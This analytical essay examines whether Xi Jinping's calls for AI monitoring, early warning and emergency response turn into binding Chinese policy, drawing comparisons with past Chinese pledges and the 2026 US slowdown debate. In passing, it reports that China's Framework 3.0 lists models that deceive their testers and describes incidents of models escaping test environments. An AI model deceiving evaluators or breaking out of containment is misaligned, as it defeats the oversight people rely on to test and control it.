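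Politburo study sessions are one of the main ways a leader sends such signals. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, writing for DigiChina, thinks they let experts inform senior leaders about an important subject and let Xi tell industry and the bureaucracy what he wants. ChinaTalk gives more weight to the second use. Party staff choose the lecturer and help fit the lecture to Xi's priorities, with up to three rehearsals. One professor spent more than three months preparing a 2013 lecture on historical materialism. The sessions therefore usually settle and broadcast a leader's view rather than introduce new policy.

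Some Politburo study sessions have visible consequences. In 2019 the Politburo held a session on blockchain, a technology for keeping shared digital records, and two years later the industry ministry quoted that session in its blockchain guidance. But ChinaTalk chose this example because guidance followed, so it doesn't show how often sessions lead to policy.

After a session, the party passes the speech down to people who have no part in making policy. The Guiyang Evening News (2025), a city newspaper in south-west China, carried the readout of the April session two days later. The Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) made it one of twelve required readings for staff and students in May. The readout's title is about self-reliance, applications and the healthy development of AI. The university's optional readings included an essay about seizing AI's historic opportunity by Gao Wen, who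 had lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018. Across all this reading, the call for emergency systems appears in a single clause, surrounded by encouragement to build and use AI.

Companies look for cues too. Samm Sacks, a specialist who attended the Shanghai conference in July 2026, told DigiChina that officials and academics there used careful language, which companies would interpret and might benefit from following.

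### Clear orders and vague ones

How officials respond depends partly on how clear the instruction is. In *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication* (2024), the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang divides the central government's directives into black ones, which clearly endorse a course of action, red ones, which clearly forbid it, and grey ones, which leave officials unsure what they may do. Ang argues that grey directives can be useful when nobody in Beijing knows what will work, because leaders can let officials experiment and give a clearer order later.

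Chinese AI policy has examples of all three. Bans on politically harmful content are red. The government's numerical targets for adopting AI agents and smart devices are black. Xi's call for monitoring, warning and emergency response systems is closer to grey, because he plainly wanted them but didn't say which risks they should cover, which ministry should build them, by when, or what would happen to officials who failed to.

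Officials usually put a target ahead of a vague request, because their superiors can check whether they have met it. After a vague request, some government bodies will write guidelines, some will repeat the phrase and others will do nothing. Modest results in the first year or two are poor evidence that the leadership was insincere, because sincere leaders who gave a vague order would probably get modest results too. A later switch to a clear order would be more informative.

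### One phrase from 2021 to 2026

Xi asked the Politburo to "construct systems for technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", in the English translation of the readout by Xinhua. Wagner and Zhou noted in DigiChina's forum that the wording was new, but that the 2021 ethical norms and the February 2025 emergency plan already referred to similar mechanisms.

The science ministry's expert committee issued ethical norms for new-generation AI on 25 September 2021, according to China Justice Observer's *China Issues Code of Ethics for New-Generation AI* (2021). The norms specify no means of enforcement, according to an introduction to the English translation, republished in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW*.

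The party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the emergency plan, which Peking University's urban governance institute called the first new version in nearly 20 years. The plan, as printed in the Zhengzhou Daily (2025), covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order. It classes cybersecurity and data security incidents as accidents, along with fires, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Any emergency service monitors, warns and responds, so Xi's phrase applied a familiar routine to a new technology.

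The table follows the phrase from these forerunners to September 2026.

| Date | Document | Matching words | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Science ministry committee's ethical norms | Similar mechanisms, in other words | Nobody, since it has no means of enforcement |
| February 2025 | National emergency plan | Similar mechanisms, in other words | Party and state bodies that handle emergencies |
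| April 2025 | Xi's speech to the Politburo | "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response" | Nobody in law, though officials are expected to follow it |
| September 2025 | TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies | Stages for monitoring and early warning, and for emergency response | Nobody directly, but companies are told to report significant incidents |
| October 2025 | Revised Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | "risk monitoring, evaluation" | The state, in general terms, with no new duties for developers |
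| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" | Officials, through budgets and incentives |
| March 2026 | Planning commission's annual report | "AI safety risk prevention and control framework" | The commission, as a task for the year |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" | Nobody |
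| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | The same Chinese words as in July | Nobody, though regulators may follow it |

The emergency guidelines come closest to carrying out Xi's request. AI Safety in China describes them as an effort to adapt emergency management to AI, as Xi had asked. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, but not loss of control. They grade each incident on four levels according to the importance of the affected service or data, the loss to business and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the most serious level. Under the guidelines, companies should set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and suspend a service or retrain a model if necessary.

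Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law contains less of the phrase than any other document in the table, even though the law has the most legal force. The state promises in the article to support AI research, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight, but the article doesn't mention early warning or emergency response. AI Safety in China notes that the article is in a chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, and that it mainly signals the government's priorities.

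The Five-Year Plan has more influence on what ministries do. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) says such plans shape officials' incentives, budgets and regulatory work for years. The drafters kept Xi's three elements in the same order, changed "technology monitoring" to "safety monitoring", and put them under the heading of managing risk throughout an AI system's life. Ministries can cite the phrase until 2030, when the plan ends, even if Xi stops using it.

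The planning commission's wording also became more specific. In its 2025 report, the commission mentioned bringing safety and ethics into AI research and applications. In its 2026 report, it called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI risks. At the same annual meetings, Miao Wei, a former industry minister who now sits on China's political advisory body, went further, proposing in a *People's Daily* article an emergency mechanism shared by several departments, with regular drills.

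Framework 3.0 contains the closest copy. There, TC260 reproduced 50 consecutive characters from the Chinese text of Xi's Shanghai speech, from the call for laws and monitoring through to human control. The framework's preface also opens with Xi's description of AI innovation, word for word, and in it TC260 promises to seek answers to the four "questions of the times" he had asked. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), said the framework isn't mandatory but gives regulators a benchmark they may follow.

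The committee also added things that Xi had not said. It called for research into shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and it devoted a nine-page appendix to managing the risks of AI agents. Xi's sentence gave the drafters an unobjectionable way to introduce this material.

### Did the words come from Xi or from the bureaucracy?

Some of the bureaucracy's work on AI safety had started before Xi spoke, so the dates in the table don't prove that it was acting on his words. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 published a draft list of current and planned AI safety standards in January 2025, three months before the Politburo session. The emergency guidelines closely follow China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents, so the committee could have written them without prompting from Xi. Wagner and Zhou doubted at the time that the speech would speed up the work of standards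 bodies, since those bodies already had detailed plans.

The phrase may also have come from scholars of emergency management. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, has lectured at three study sessions, most recently on emergency management in 2019. According to ChinaTalk, Xi's wording echoed the early-warning language in the founding document of the safety association that Xue helps to lead. The link is plausible, but monitoring and warning are such common terms in Chinese emergency planning that Xi's speechwriters could have found them in many places.

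Two other expressions in the Shanghai speech are better evidence that a leader's wording can come from lower-level documents. The first is "prevent loss of control". As China Daily reported, TC260 added a principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control to Framework 2.0 in September 2025, ten months before Xi used the expression in Shanghai. The second is "inherent and secondary risks", which Rebecca Arcesati read as a possible sign that Xi was worried about flaws in the design of AI models. Framework 2.0 had already divided AI risks into inherent, application and secondary risks, although Geopolitechs translates the last category as "derivative".

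If Xi's speechwriters took the pair from TC260, it is weaker evidence than Arcesati thought. The inherent risks in Framework 3.0 include models whose safety training has not worked and models that deceive their testers, but also biased data, faulty chips and foreign export controls that cut off supplies. The committee lists AI escaping human control as a secondary risk. An official who knew TC260's categories could have taken Xi's phrase to mean the whole list.

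Most likely, specialists supplied much of the vocabulary, the leadership chose some of it and gave it authority, and drafters then copied the approved version. The 50 identical characters in Framework 3.0 can hardly be a coincidence, but "prevent loss of control" is a common enough phrase that two groups of writers could have used it independently. Both groups may also have taken advice from the Cyberspace Administration, which guides TC260's work on the frameworks.

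A speech can help an outsider predict policy even if the speech doesn't affect that policy. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that ministries are already preparing emergency rules for AI. If they are, there is a 50% chance that Xi will mention the subject, and if they aren't, a 10% chance. If they are preparing rules, there is an 80% chance that they will issue them within a year, and if they aren't, a 10% chance, whether or not Xi mentions the subject.

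In this example, which uses invented starting figures, the outsider initially sees a 40% chance that work on the rules is already under way and a 38% chance that the rules will appear. After hearing Xi mention the subject, the outsider raises these estimates to 77% and 64%. The forecast rises because the speech is evidence of an agenda that already exists.

But an outsider who had read the ministries' plans would have known that they were preparing the rules, and would have put the probability at 80% both before and after the speech. Foreigners who study Xi's speeches closely but ignore committee papers are therefore likely to overestimate how much new information the speeches contain.

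Who proposed a phrase matters more for judging what Xi believes. If specialists proposed it, the phrase is good evidence that they are concerned about the risk, but weaker evidence that Xi is, since he may have approved it as a sensible line in a long text. It still shows that nobody with the power to remove it objected strongly enough to do so.

### Much repetition, few duties

By September 2026 the phrase had reached a national plan and a major technical framework, but the documents in the table gave AI developers few firm duties, and none specifically about loss of control. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, told DigiChina that the new Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one. AI Safety in China found that the only AI risks the plan gives as concrete examples in its safety provisions are "data abuse, deepfakes, and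 privacy breaches". None of these involves a system that people can't stop. The drafters had reason to keep a five-year plan general about risks, but they were quite specific about technologies, and called for exploring ways to develop artificial general intelligence.

They were also more specific about jobs than about catastrophe. The plan asks officials to monitor AI's effects on employment, help people keep their jobs and retrain workers. Economic goals come with figures and money. The head of the planning commission cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. Triolo reported that large banks were lending more to technology companies as the plan came out, and that some aimed to increase loans to innovative firms by about 30%. A local official setting priorities could see what success in adopting AI would look like, but would have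 much more trouble finding a measure of readiness for loss of control.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry that helps set AI standards, ranked AI risks by priority in November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT weighed how much harm a risk would do, how likely it was and how mature the technology was. It gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries. It gave "medium-low priority" to loss of control over artificial general intelligence, because it considered this risk unlikely in the near term, though extremely severe. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

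This ranking depends on how much weight severity gets. Suppose a chatbot leak has a 90% chance of happening over the next few years and would do 1 unit of harm, while loss of control has a 1% chance and would do 1,000 units. The expected harm is 0.9 units from the leak and 10 from loss of control. Ranking by expected harm would put loss of control below the leak only if its chance were under 0.09%. CAICT's third criterion moves loss of control further down the ranking, because the technology that could cause a catastrophe counts as immature until shortly before it becomes dangerous.

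CAICT published its ranking before the incidents, described in Framework 3.0, in which models broke out of their test environments. The case for calling the risk remote has weakened since then. The ranking still shows that, seven months after Xi called for early warning, an influential state institute felt free to put the most extreme danger near the bottom of its list. Xi had not said which risks came first, so CAICT wasn't contradicting him.

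Experts have proposed more ambitious versions of the same three systems. In November 2025 about 40 specialists led by Zeng Yi and Cambridge University's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published a report through the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises. They recommended early warning across borders and emergency procedures that could halt a model's deployment. Yet the official readouts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions did not mention AI safety.

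Non-binding documents can lead to binding rules, sometimes quickly. TC260 published its first framework in September 2024. By October 2025, standards for labelling AI-generated content, part of the programme for carrying out that framework, were in force. Labelling helps the party control information, so it had powerful support. Ethics rules have developed more slowly, but they have also become more specific since the unenforced norms of 2021. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET* describes a draft regulation that required ethics committees to recheck approved AI projects at least once a year, and the riskiest ones every six months. Emergency reviews would normally have to finish within 72 hours. China released a final trial version of the regulation in April 2026.

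A comprehensive AI law seems further away. In March 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, promised to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, in almost the same words as the year before. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told DigiChina that the new Five-Year Plan favours "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and step in once a concrete danger appears. Monitoring, warning and emergency response fit this approach well. They are useful against dangers that build up visibly and can still be contained, but much less useful if the first serious failure is irreversible.

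Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led the drafting of a model AI law, has proposed giving the State Council explicit legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions. This would authorize a named body to act before an emergency, which none of the documents in the table does. But Zhou concedes that Chinese legal experts don't yet agree that the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

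## What followed earlier Chinese declarations

It is too early to say whether Chinese leaders' statements about AI will lead to firm obligations for developers, but China's older declarations on other subjects can be compared with what it did next. If costless statements carry information, those declarations should have helped outsiders predict China's actions.

### Why a government might keep its word

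Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) explains why governments often tell the truth even when lying carries no immediate penalty. A government wants other governments to believe it in future disputes. If they catch it bluffing, they ignore its words for a while, and it has to make concessions or move troops where a message would have been enough. Governments therefore usually bluff only over issues that matter a great deal to them, and admit when they don't care enough to fight.

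Sartori's book *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) applies this to China. Beijing had threatened to take Taiwan and had not done so. In 1950 it warned that it would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed into the North. Washington dismissed the warning, and China entered the war after the troops crossed.

Suppose each year of being believed is worth 1 to Beijing, and it would lose five such years if caught lying. If others catch half of all lies, the expected loss from a lie is 2.5, and Beijing will tell the truth whenever lying would gain it less than that. If exposure came ten years later, and Beijing valued each year a tenth less than the year before, the expected loss would fall to about 0.9, so Beijing would have less reason to be truthful. On this theory, a promise is least reliable when the stakes are high and a breach would take years to discover. Both conditions could apply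 to a promise to hold back secret AI work.

The theory is about threats in disputes, so applying it to promises of restraint extends it. Political scientists also disagree about how far a reputation carries over from one issue to another, so breaking a promise about hacking may do little harm to a government's credibility on AI.

### The nuclear pledge of 1964

When China tested its first nuclear bomb, in October 1964, its government declared that it would never "at any time and under any circumstances" be the first to use nuclear weapons. China gave up little by making this pledge, because a country with one tested device had nothing to gain from attacking a superpower first.

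China has kept its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but this is weak evidence that it meant the pledge, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, including the United States, which has never made such a pledge. The weapons China built are better evidence, because they were of little use for starting a nuclear war. According to *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010), China went more than three decades without developing the forces or doctrine to overcome its vulnerability to an American or Soviet first strike.

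Poverty and lack of skill only partly explain why China's nuclear force was small, since it stayed small after money and expertise became available in the early 1980s. Fravel and Medeiros point to senior leaders' belief that a few weapons able to survive an attack and strike back were enough, and to organisational and political obstacles to changing doctrine. The pledge was informative if the leaders' beliefs were the main cause, because the same beliefs produced both the pledge and the small force, but if the obstacles were the main cause, the pledge may only have matched what China could manage.

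More recently the pledge has been a poorer guide. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned that new American weapons could put strong pressure on China to expand its nuclear force or adopt a first-use posture. A related Belfer Center brief, *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, still called a dramatic increase unlikely and predicted a modest one. The Pentagon has since estimated that China's stockpile grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, and has forecast over 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 satellite images showed about 300 new missile silos.

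The Chinese government repeated its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first in a white paper in November 2025. A larger force is compatible with the pledge, because China may want more weapons so that enough would survive an American attack. But the wording of the pledge gave no sign that the number of Chinese warheads had tripled.

### Two statements at one press conference

On 25 September 2015, Xi made statements about the South China Sea and about hacking while standing beside President Obama at the White House. The speaker, occasion and foreign audience were the same, so Xi's general honesty can't explain why the outcomes on the two issues differed.

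Xi said about the Spratly (Nansha) Islands, where China was building artificial islands, that "China does not intend to pursue militarization", according to the transcript in Public Papers of the Presidents' *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* records that the remark surprised many American officials, who immediately tried to build on it although its meaning was unclear. Xinhua's *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015) applied the remark to the islands by name, so it was not an interpreting error.

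Xi had stated an intention without giving a date or saying what would count as militarisation. In August 2014, China had turned down an American and Philippine proposal to freeze island-building, according to a chronology in FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). By the end of 2016, satellite images showed anti-aircraft guns on the islands. In 2018, American media reported that China had installed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest. In 2022, the American commander in the region said China had fully militarised at least those three.

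Chinese officials described the weapons as defensive installations on Chinese territory and blamed American naval patrols. Xi may have meant what he said and changed his mind as the dispute worsened. Whether or not he did, an outsider who took his statement as a forecast would have been wrong within about a year.

On hacking, Xi said that neither government would "engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual properties". Obama's version limited the promise to theft "for commercial advantage". Beijing made this promise under threat, so it was not entirely cheap talk. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with economic espionage in 2014, and nine days before the press conference Obama said his government was ready to take countermeasures, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* recounts.

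FireEye, an American network security company, tracked 72 groups that it believed worked from China or for Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 cases in which they had broken into a network, 182 of them in the United States. Activity fell steeply:

- In April 2014 researchers recorded more than 70 intrusions, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).
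- From autumn 2015 there were fewer than ten active intrusions a month, on Lawfare's reading of FireEye's chart.
- Over two years the number fell by 90%, as Reuters reported in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

Most of the decline in Chinese hacking came before Xi's promise. FireEye dated its start to mid-2014 and attributed it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure. It thought a further drop just before Xi's visit might have been an attempt to avoid bad publicity. Someone who extended the earlier trend and ignored the promise would have made much the same forecast as someone who relied on the promise. Thirteen groups kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after Xi made it.

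The figures cover only the activity FireEye could see, mainly through its customers and products. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* warned that the hackers might have become stealthier or moved to other targets. The security company Kaspersky had reported that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation firms nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

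By 2018 experts disagreed about whether China was keeping its cyber agreement with the United States. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that attacks fell in the first year but that Chinese hackers re-emerged in 2017, in breach of the agreement's letter and spirit (SC Media, *Decline in Chinese cyberattacks against U.S. suggests attacks getting more efficient*). CNAS (2018), an American think tank, saw little evidence of intrusions that plainly broke the agreement's terms, which it considered ambiguous. In July James Lewis of CSIS said that most people thought the deal was holding but that the trade war might destroy it (Charlie Mitchell, *CSIS' Lewis*, 2018). In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement (C4ISRNET, *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working*, 2018).

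The evidence of a breach grew stronger after that. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two hackers with stealing business secrets in association with China's state security ministry, and in 2021 they charged three of the ministry's officers and a hacker over another such campaign. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested that Beijing may have intended all along to keep stealing without getting caught. More recently Washington has worried most about Chinese intrusions into telephone networks and infrastructure, which the 2015 promise doesn't cover.

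The promise was therefore a fair guide to China's conduct for the first year or so, but a poor one afterwards. Its wording was also open to dispute. For example, FireEye noted that stolen navigation technology could serve military as well as commercial purposes, so an outsider who detects a theft may not know whether it broke the promise.

### The carbon pledge of 2020

In September 2020 Xi told the UN General Assembly that China aimed to reach peak carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and carbon neutrality before 2060, meaning it would remove as much carbon dioxide as it emitted. China gave up nothing by announcing these goals, and for decades nobody will be able to show that it has missed the second one. Sartori's theory implies that such a promise deserves little weight.

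Yet officials did more to carry it out than they did for either of the 2015 statements. In 2021 the leadership created a group under a vice premier to oversee the work, and the party and government issued a general plan and a detailed one for reaching the peak. Ministries and provinces then wrote their own plans. A national carbon market opened the same year, although China had already announced one by the time of the 2015 press conference. At first the market covered only power companies.

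In December 2020 Xi also set a target of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030, which China passed in 2024. Independent analysts estimated that Chinese emissions were flat or falling slightly from early 2024 to late 2025. In September 2025 Xi added a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035.

However, Chinese authorities approved more than 200 gigawatts of new coal power in 2022 and 2023, and the government acknowledged in 2023 that it was behind on its target for emissions per unit of economic output. China would probably have built much of the wind and solar power without the pledge, because it dominates the manufacture of solar panels and wants to import less fuel. Outsiders could still have learned from Xi's announcement which of several competing interests the leadership had decided to support.

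### What seems to separate the outcomes

| Declaration | Could outsiders check it? | Chinese body with the task | Interest in breaking it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964: no first use of nuclear weapons | Only in a war, though the force gives clues | The missile force | Weak at first, then stronger as American weapons improved | No breach, but a rapid build-up since 2020 |
| 2015: no militarisation of the Spratlys | Hardly, without a definition | None announced | Strong | Missiles on at least three islands |
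| 2015: no commercial cyber theft | Partly, if they could establish the motive | None announced, apart from a joint dialogue with Washington | Strong in important technologies | Fewer known intrusions, then a return |
| 2020: carbon peak and neutrality | Yes for the peak, but not until 2060 for neutrality | A leadership group, ministries and provinces | Mixed, since coal regions lose and clean industries gain | Plans, a carbon market and fast growth in clean power, but also new coal plants |

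Declarations seem to predict conduct better when their wording is specific, a Chinese body is responsible for carrying them out, and no powerful interest stands in the way. The carbon pledge comes closest to meeting all three, and the Spratly statement met none. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which China signed in 1996, met them only in part. Its wording was specific, but China's army and weapons scientists had deep reservations about it.

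Four chosen cases can't show what share of all Chinese declarations are kept. These four are well known partly because of what happened next, and nobody has counted the hundreds of forgotten ones. Even if the four were a random sample and two counted as kept, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 93%. Three yes-or-no conditions also have eight possible combinations, twice the number of cases, so it is easy to find a pattern that fits.

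With that caveat, the pattern suggests that China is more likely to follow through on Xi's call for AI monitoring and emergency systems than on any promise to slow the most advanced AI work. Xi's call already appears in a Five-Year Plan, and several bodies have reason to work on it. A promise to slow down would face a strong opposing interest, much as the Spratly statement did.

### Predicting policy from the *People's Daily*

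A larger test uses the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper. In *Reading China*, Chan and Zhong (2018) collected 1,910,989 articles that the newspaper published between May 1946 and March 2019, about 12% of them on the front page. Editors put what the leadership considers important on the front page, so a change in what appears there may reveal a change in priorities before policy changes.

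Chan and Zhong's Policy Change Index works in three steps:

1. For each quarter, they train a neural network on articles from the previous five years to guess from the text and a few other details, such as length, whether an article appeared on the front page.
2. They measure its accuracy on articles from those five years that they had kept out of the training, and then on articles from the new quarter.
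3. The index is the difference between the two scores, whichever is higher.

The network's F1 score combines the share of its front-page predictions that are right with the share of real front-page articles that it finds. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because a network that never predicted "front page" would be right 88% of the time. If the network scores 0.7 on the old articles and 0.5 on the new ones, the index is 0.2. A large value means the old rules for choosing front-page stories no longer fit, or suddenly fit much better.

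Chan and Zhong compared the index with 13 major events from histories of the Chinese economy. It rose sharply months before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the economic reforms of 1978, their acceleration in 1993 and their slowdown in the mid-2000s. It also rose in early 2013, before two opposing initiatives under Xi. The index starts in 1951, after the earliest event, and on a generous count it anticipated six of the remaining 12.

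The index missed the start of the Cultural Revolution because Mao planned it in secret, and the 2008 stimulus package because it was a response to a sudden crisis. It also missed the halt to reform after the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which the newspaper barely discussed. The index can only pick up changes that the party wants to publicise.

Chan and Zhong report no major false alarms, but they set no fixed threshold for how large a rise must be to count, and they give no formal hit rate. Without a count of false alarms, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for the index. They also chose the five-year window after trying others, and they used a model of word meanings trained on articles up to 2017, so their test of the early decades used some information from later years. The index also doesn't show what will change, so they had to read samples of the articles that the network had misclassified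 to find out.

The index's makers have also applied it to foreign policy. The Mercatus Center's *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* reports that in spring 2019 the *People's Daily* was not preparing its readers for concessions in the trade talks with Washington. The index pointed to a breakdown in the talks, which came two weeks later. In 2020 the index detected an unusual emphasis on military power a few months before Chinese fighter jets crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait. The makers chose to describe these two successes, and both are predictions of toughness, so neither tests whether China keeps a promise of restraint abroad.

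### Comparing one directive with the next

Chang, Ang and Sun (2026) ask in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* whether a later Chinese policy directive continues, broadens, narrows or reverses an earlier one, or deals with something else. They had experts label 1,000 pairs of directives and trained a language model on the labels.

The task is difficult even for people. Two experts chose the same label for 76% of a sample of 119 pairs. Their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.53, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, agreement with the expert labels was 0.52 for the trained model's labels and 0.34 for those of the best model without special training.

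Chang and colleagues then applied the trained model to Chinese AI policy from 1980 to 2024 and counted 1,147 cases of broadening, 86 of narrowing and 18 reversals since Xi took power. They see this as evidence against the idea that China has steadily tightened its AI policy. But their definition of broadening includes stricter obligations as well as more money or wider coverage, and narrowing includes relaxing the rules, so the totals can't show whether China was promoting AI or restraining it.

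In one study, reversals make up only 1.4% of the changes in Chinese AI directives, which suggests that new directives seldom undo earlier ones. Official text is thus a fairly good guide to later official text. The study doesn't compare directives with what companies and officials did.

Reversals can also be hard to spot. China introduced its zero-COVID policy as epidemic control but described ending it in terms of economic growth and social stability. If Beijing abandoned a commitment on AI safety, it might do so in a document about industry that never mentioned "loss of control", and a search for only that phrase would miss the change.

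These cases suggest that Chinese texts may predict domestic policy fairly well and restraint abroad badly. To carry out a policy at home, the party has to tell millions of officials what it wants, and outsiders can read many of the same instructions. It could put missiles on an island or let hackers resume hacking without instructing so many people. A promise to limit advanced AI would fall somewhere in between, because Chinese laboratories, local governments and investors would all have to change their plans. If Beijing meant to keep such a promise, the *People's Daily* would probably start explaining to Chinese readers why slower progress was good for China.

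## How the statements held up in the autumn of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, China had to respond to an American proposal to slow down AI development, but it made no promise to limit advanced AI. Between September and early December, Chinese ministries criticised the proposal, Xi discussed AI with President Donald Trump at two summits, and senior Chinese advisers publicly gave their views on slowing down. Outsiders who had tried to work out what Xi meant in July could now compare his words with some of China's conduct.

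### A slowdown with chip controls attached

Trump and Xi had met once that year, in Beijing in May, and agreed to set up a trade council, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Their next meeting was due in Washington in late September. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that the leading AI laboratories must improve their models more slowly. Within hours Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps.

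Besides calling for a slowdown, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, lists two further requests in its investigation *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei called for stronger measures against distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of a rival's. He also wanted the United States and other countries to try to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development. Under these proposals, China would have slowed down while the United States made it harder for China to catch up.

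### What Beijing rejected

On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the global governance of AI. The Global Times gave two accounts of what Guo was answering. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) presents the remark as a response to the American "slow down" narrative. The newspaper's investigation two days later presents it as a response to a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. If the second account is right, Guo was objecting to a description of China as a threat and may have said nothing about whether laboratories should slow down, although many people took the remark as a rejection of the slowdown.

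The commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks that the ministry responded to one businessman's blog as if the American government had written it, and the headline calls Beijing's answer "a Cold War script". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, pointed out that Amodei contradicted himself by accepting that pacing AI would eventually need China's cooperation while openly wanting to widen the American lead.

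These replies carry much less authority than a plenum decision or a speech by Xi. A spokesperson's answer and a newspaper investigation show what officials were willing to say that week, and Beijing could have changed its position later without contradicting Xi.

### The sceptics' argument turned round

The Global Times also doubted that the American executives meant what they said. It argued that a company that believed in slowing down would act on that belief, and listed what Anthropic was doing instead. Anthropic had agreed computing deals worth at least $180 billion with three suppliers, and was paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month. It was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and Amodei's essay appeared the day after those plans became public. OpenAI, which had endorsed the slowdown, had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in the month.

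American sceptics make the same argument about Xi. A company gives up little by talking about danger and may gain investors, friendly regulators and a slower competitor, so a worried company and an unworried one might both talk that way. Some Americans agreed, including David Sacks, a former White House AI official, who told the companies to "stop pretending" that their motive was purely altruistic.

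The spending is weaker evidence than the newspaper suggested. A company can fear a race and still buy computing power because it expects its rivals to keep going, just as a government can fear losing control of AI and still set targets for adopting it. Some of the contracts also run for ten years, so they would be useful even after a long pause. Beijing couldn't tell from the deals alone whether a company's stated fears were sincere.

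The American government's opposition to the proposal gave Beijing a better reason for doubt. Trump told reporters that month that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable but also to stay ahead. The Chinese experts Qi interviewed concluded that both American camps wanted to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down".

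Some of the distrust has little to do with American motives. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Straits Times, Lily Kuo writes that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by simply shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. A leadership that confident in its police could sincerely want AI under human control and still see no need to slow down. Its refusal would then be evidence that it worried less than Amodei did, but not that Xi had been lying in July.

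### What the two presidents agreed

China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their first dialogue on AI shortly before the Washington summit, as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Beijing had therefore assigned the subject to officials who also negotiate tariffs. The same ministry had accused Washington of seeking hegemony ten days earlier.

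On 24 September, at the White House, Xi said that the two countries should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as showing some openness to setting boundaries. But Xi had used the same phrase since 2023, so repeating it in Washington should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Trump had written earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper read as opposition to new guardrails.

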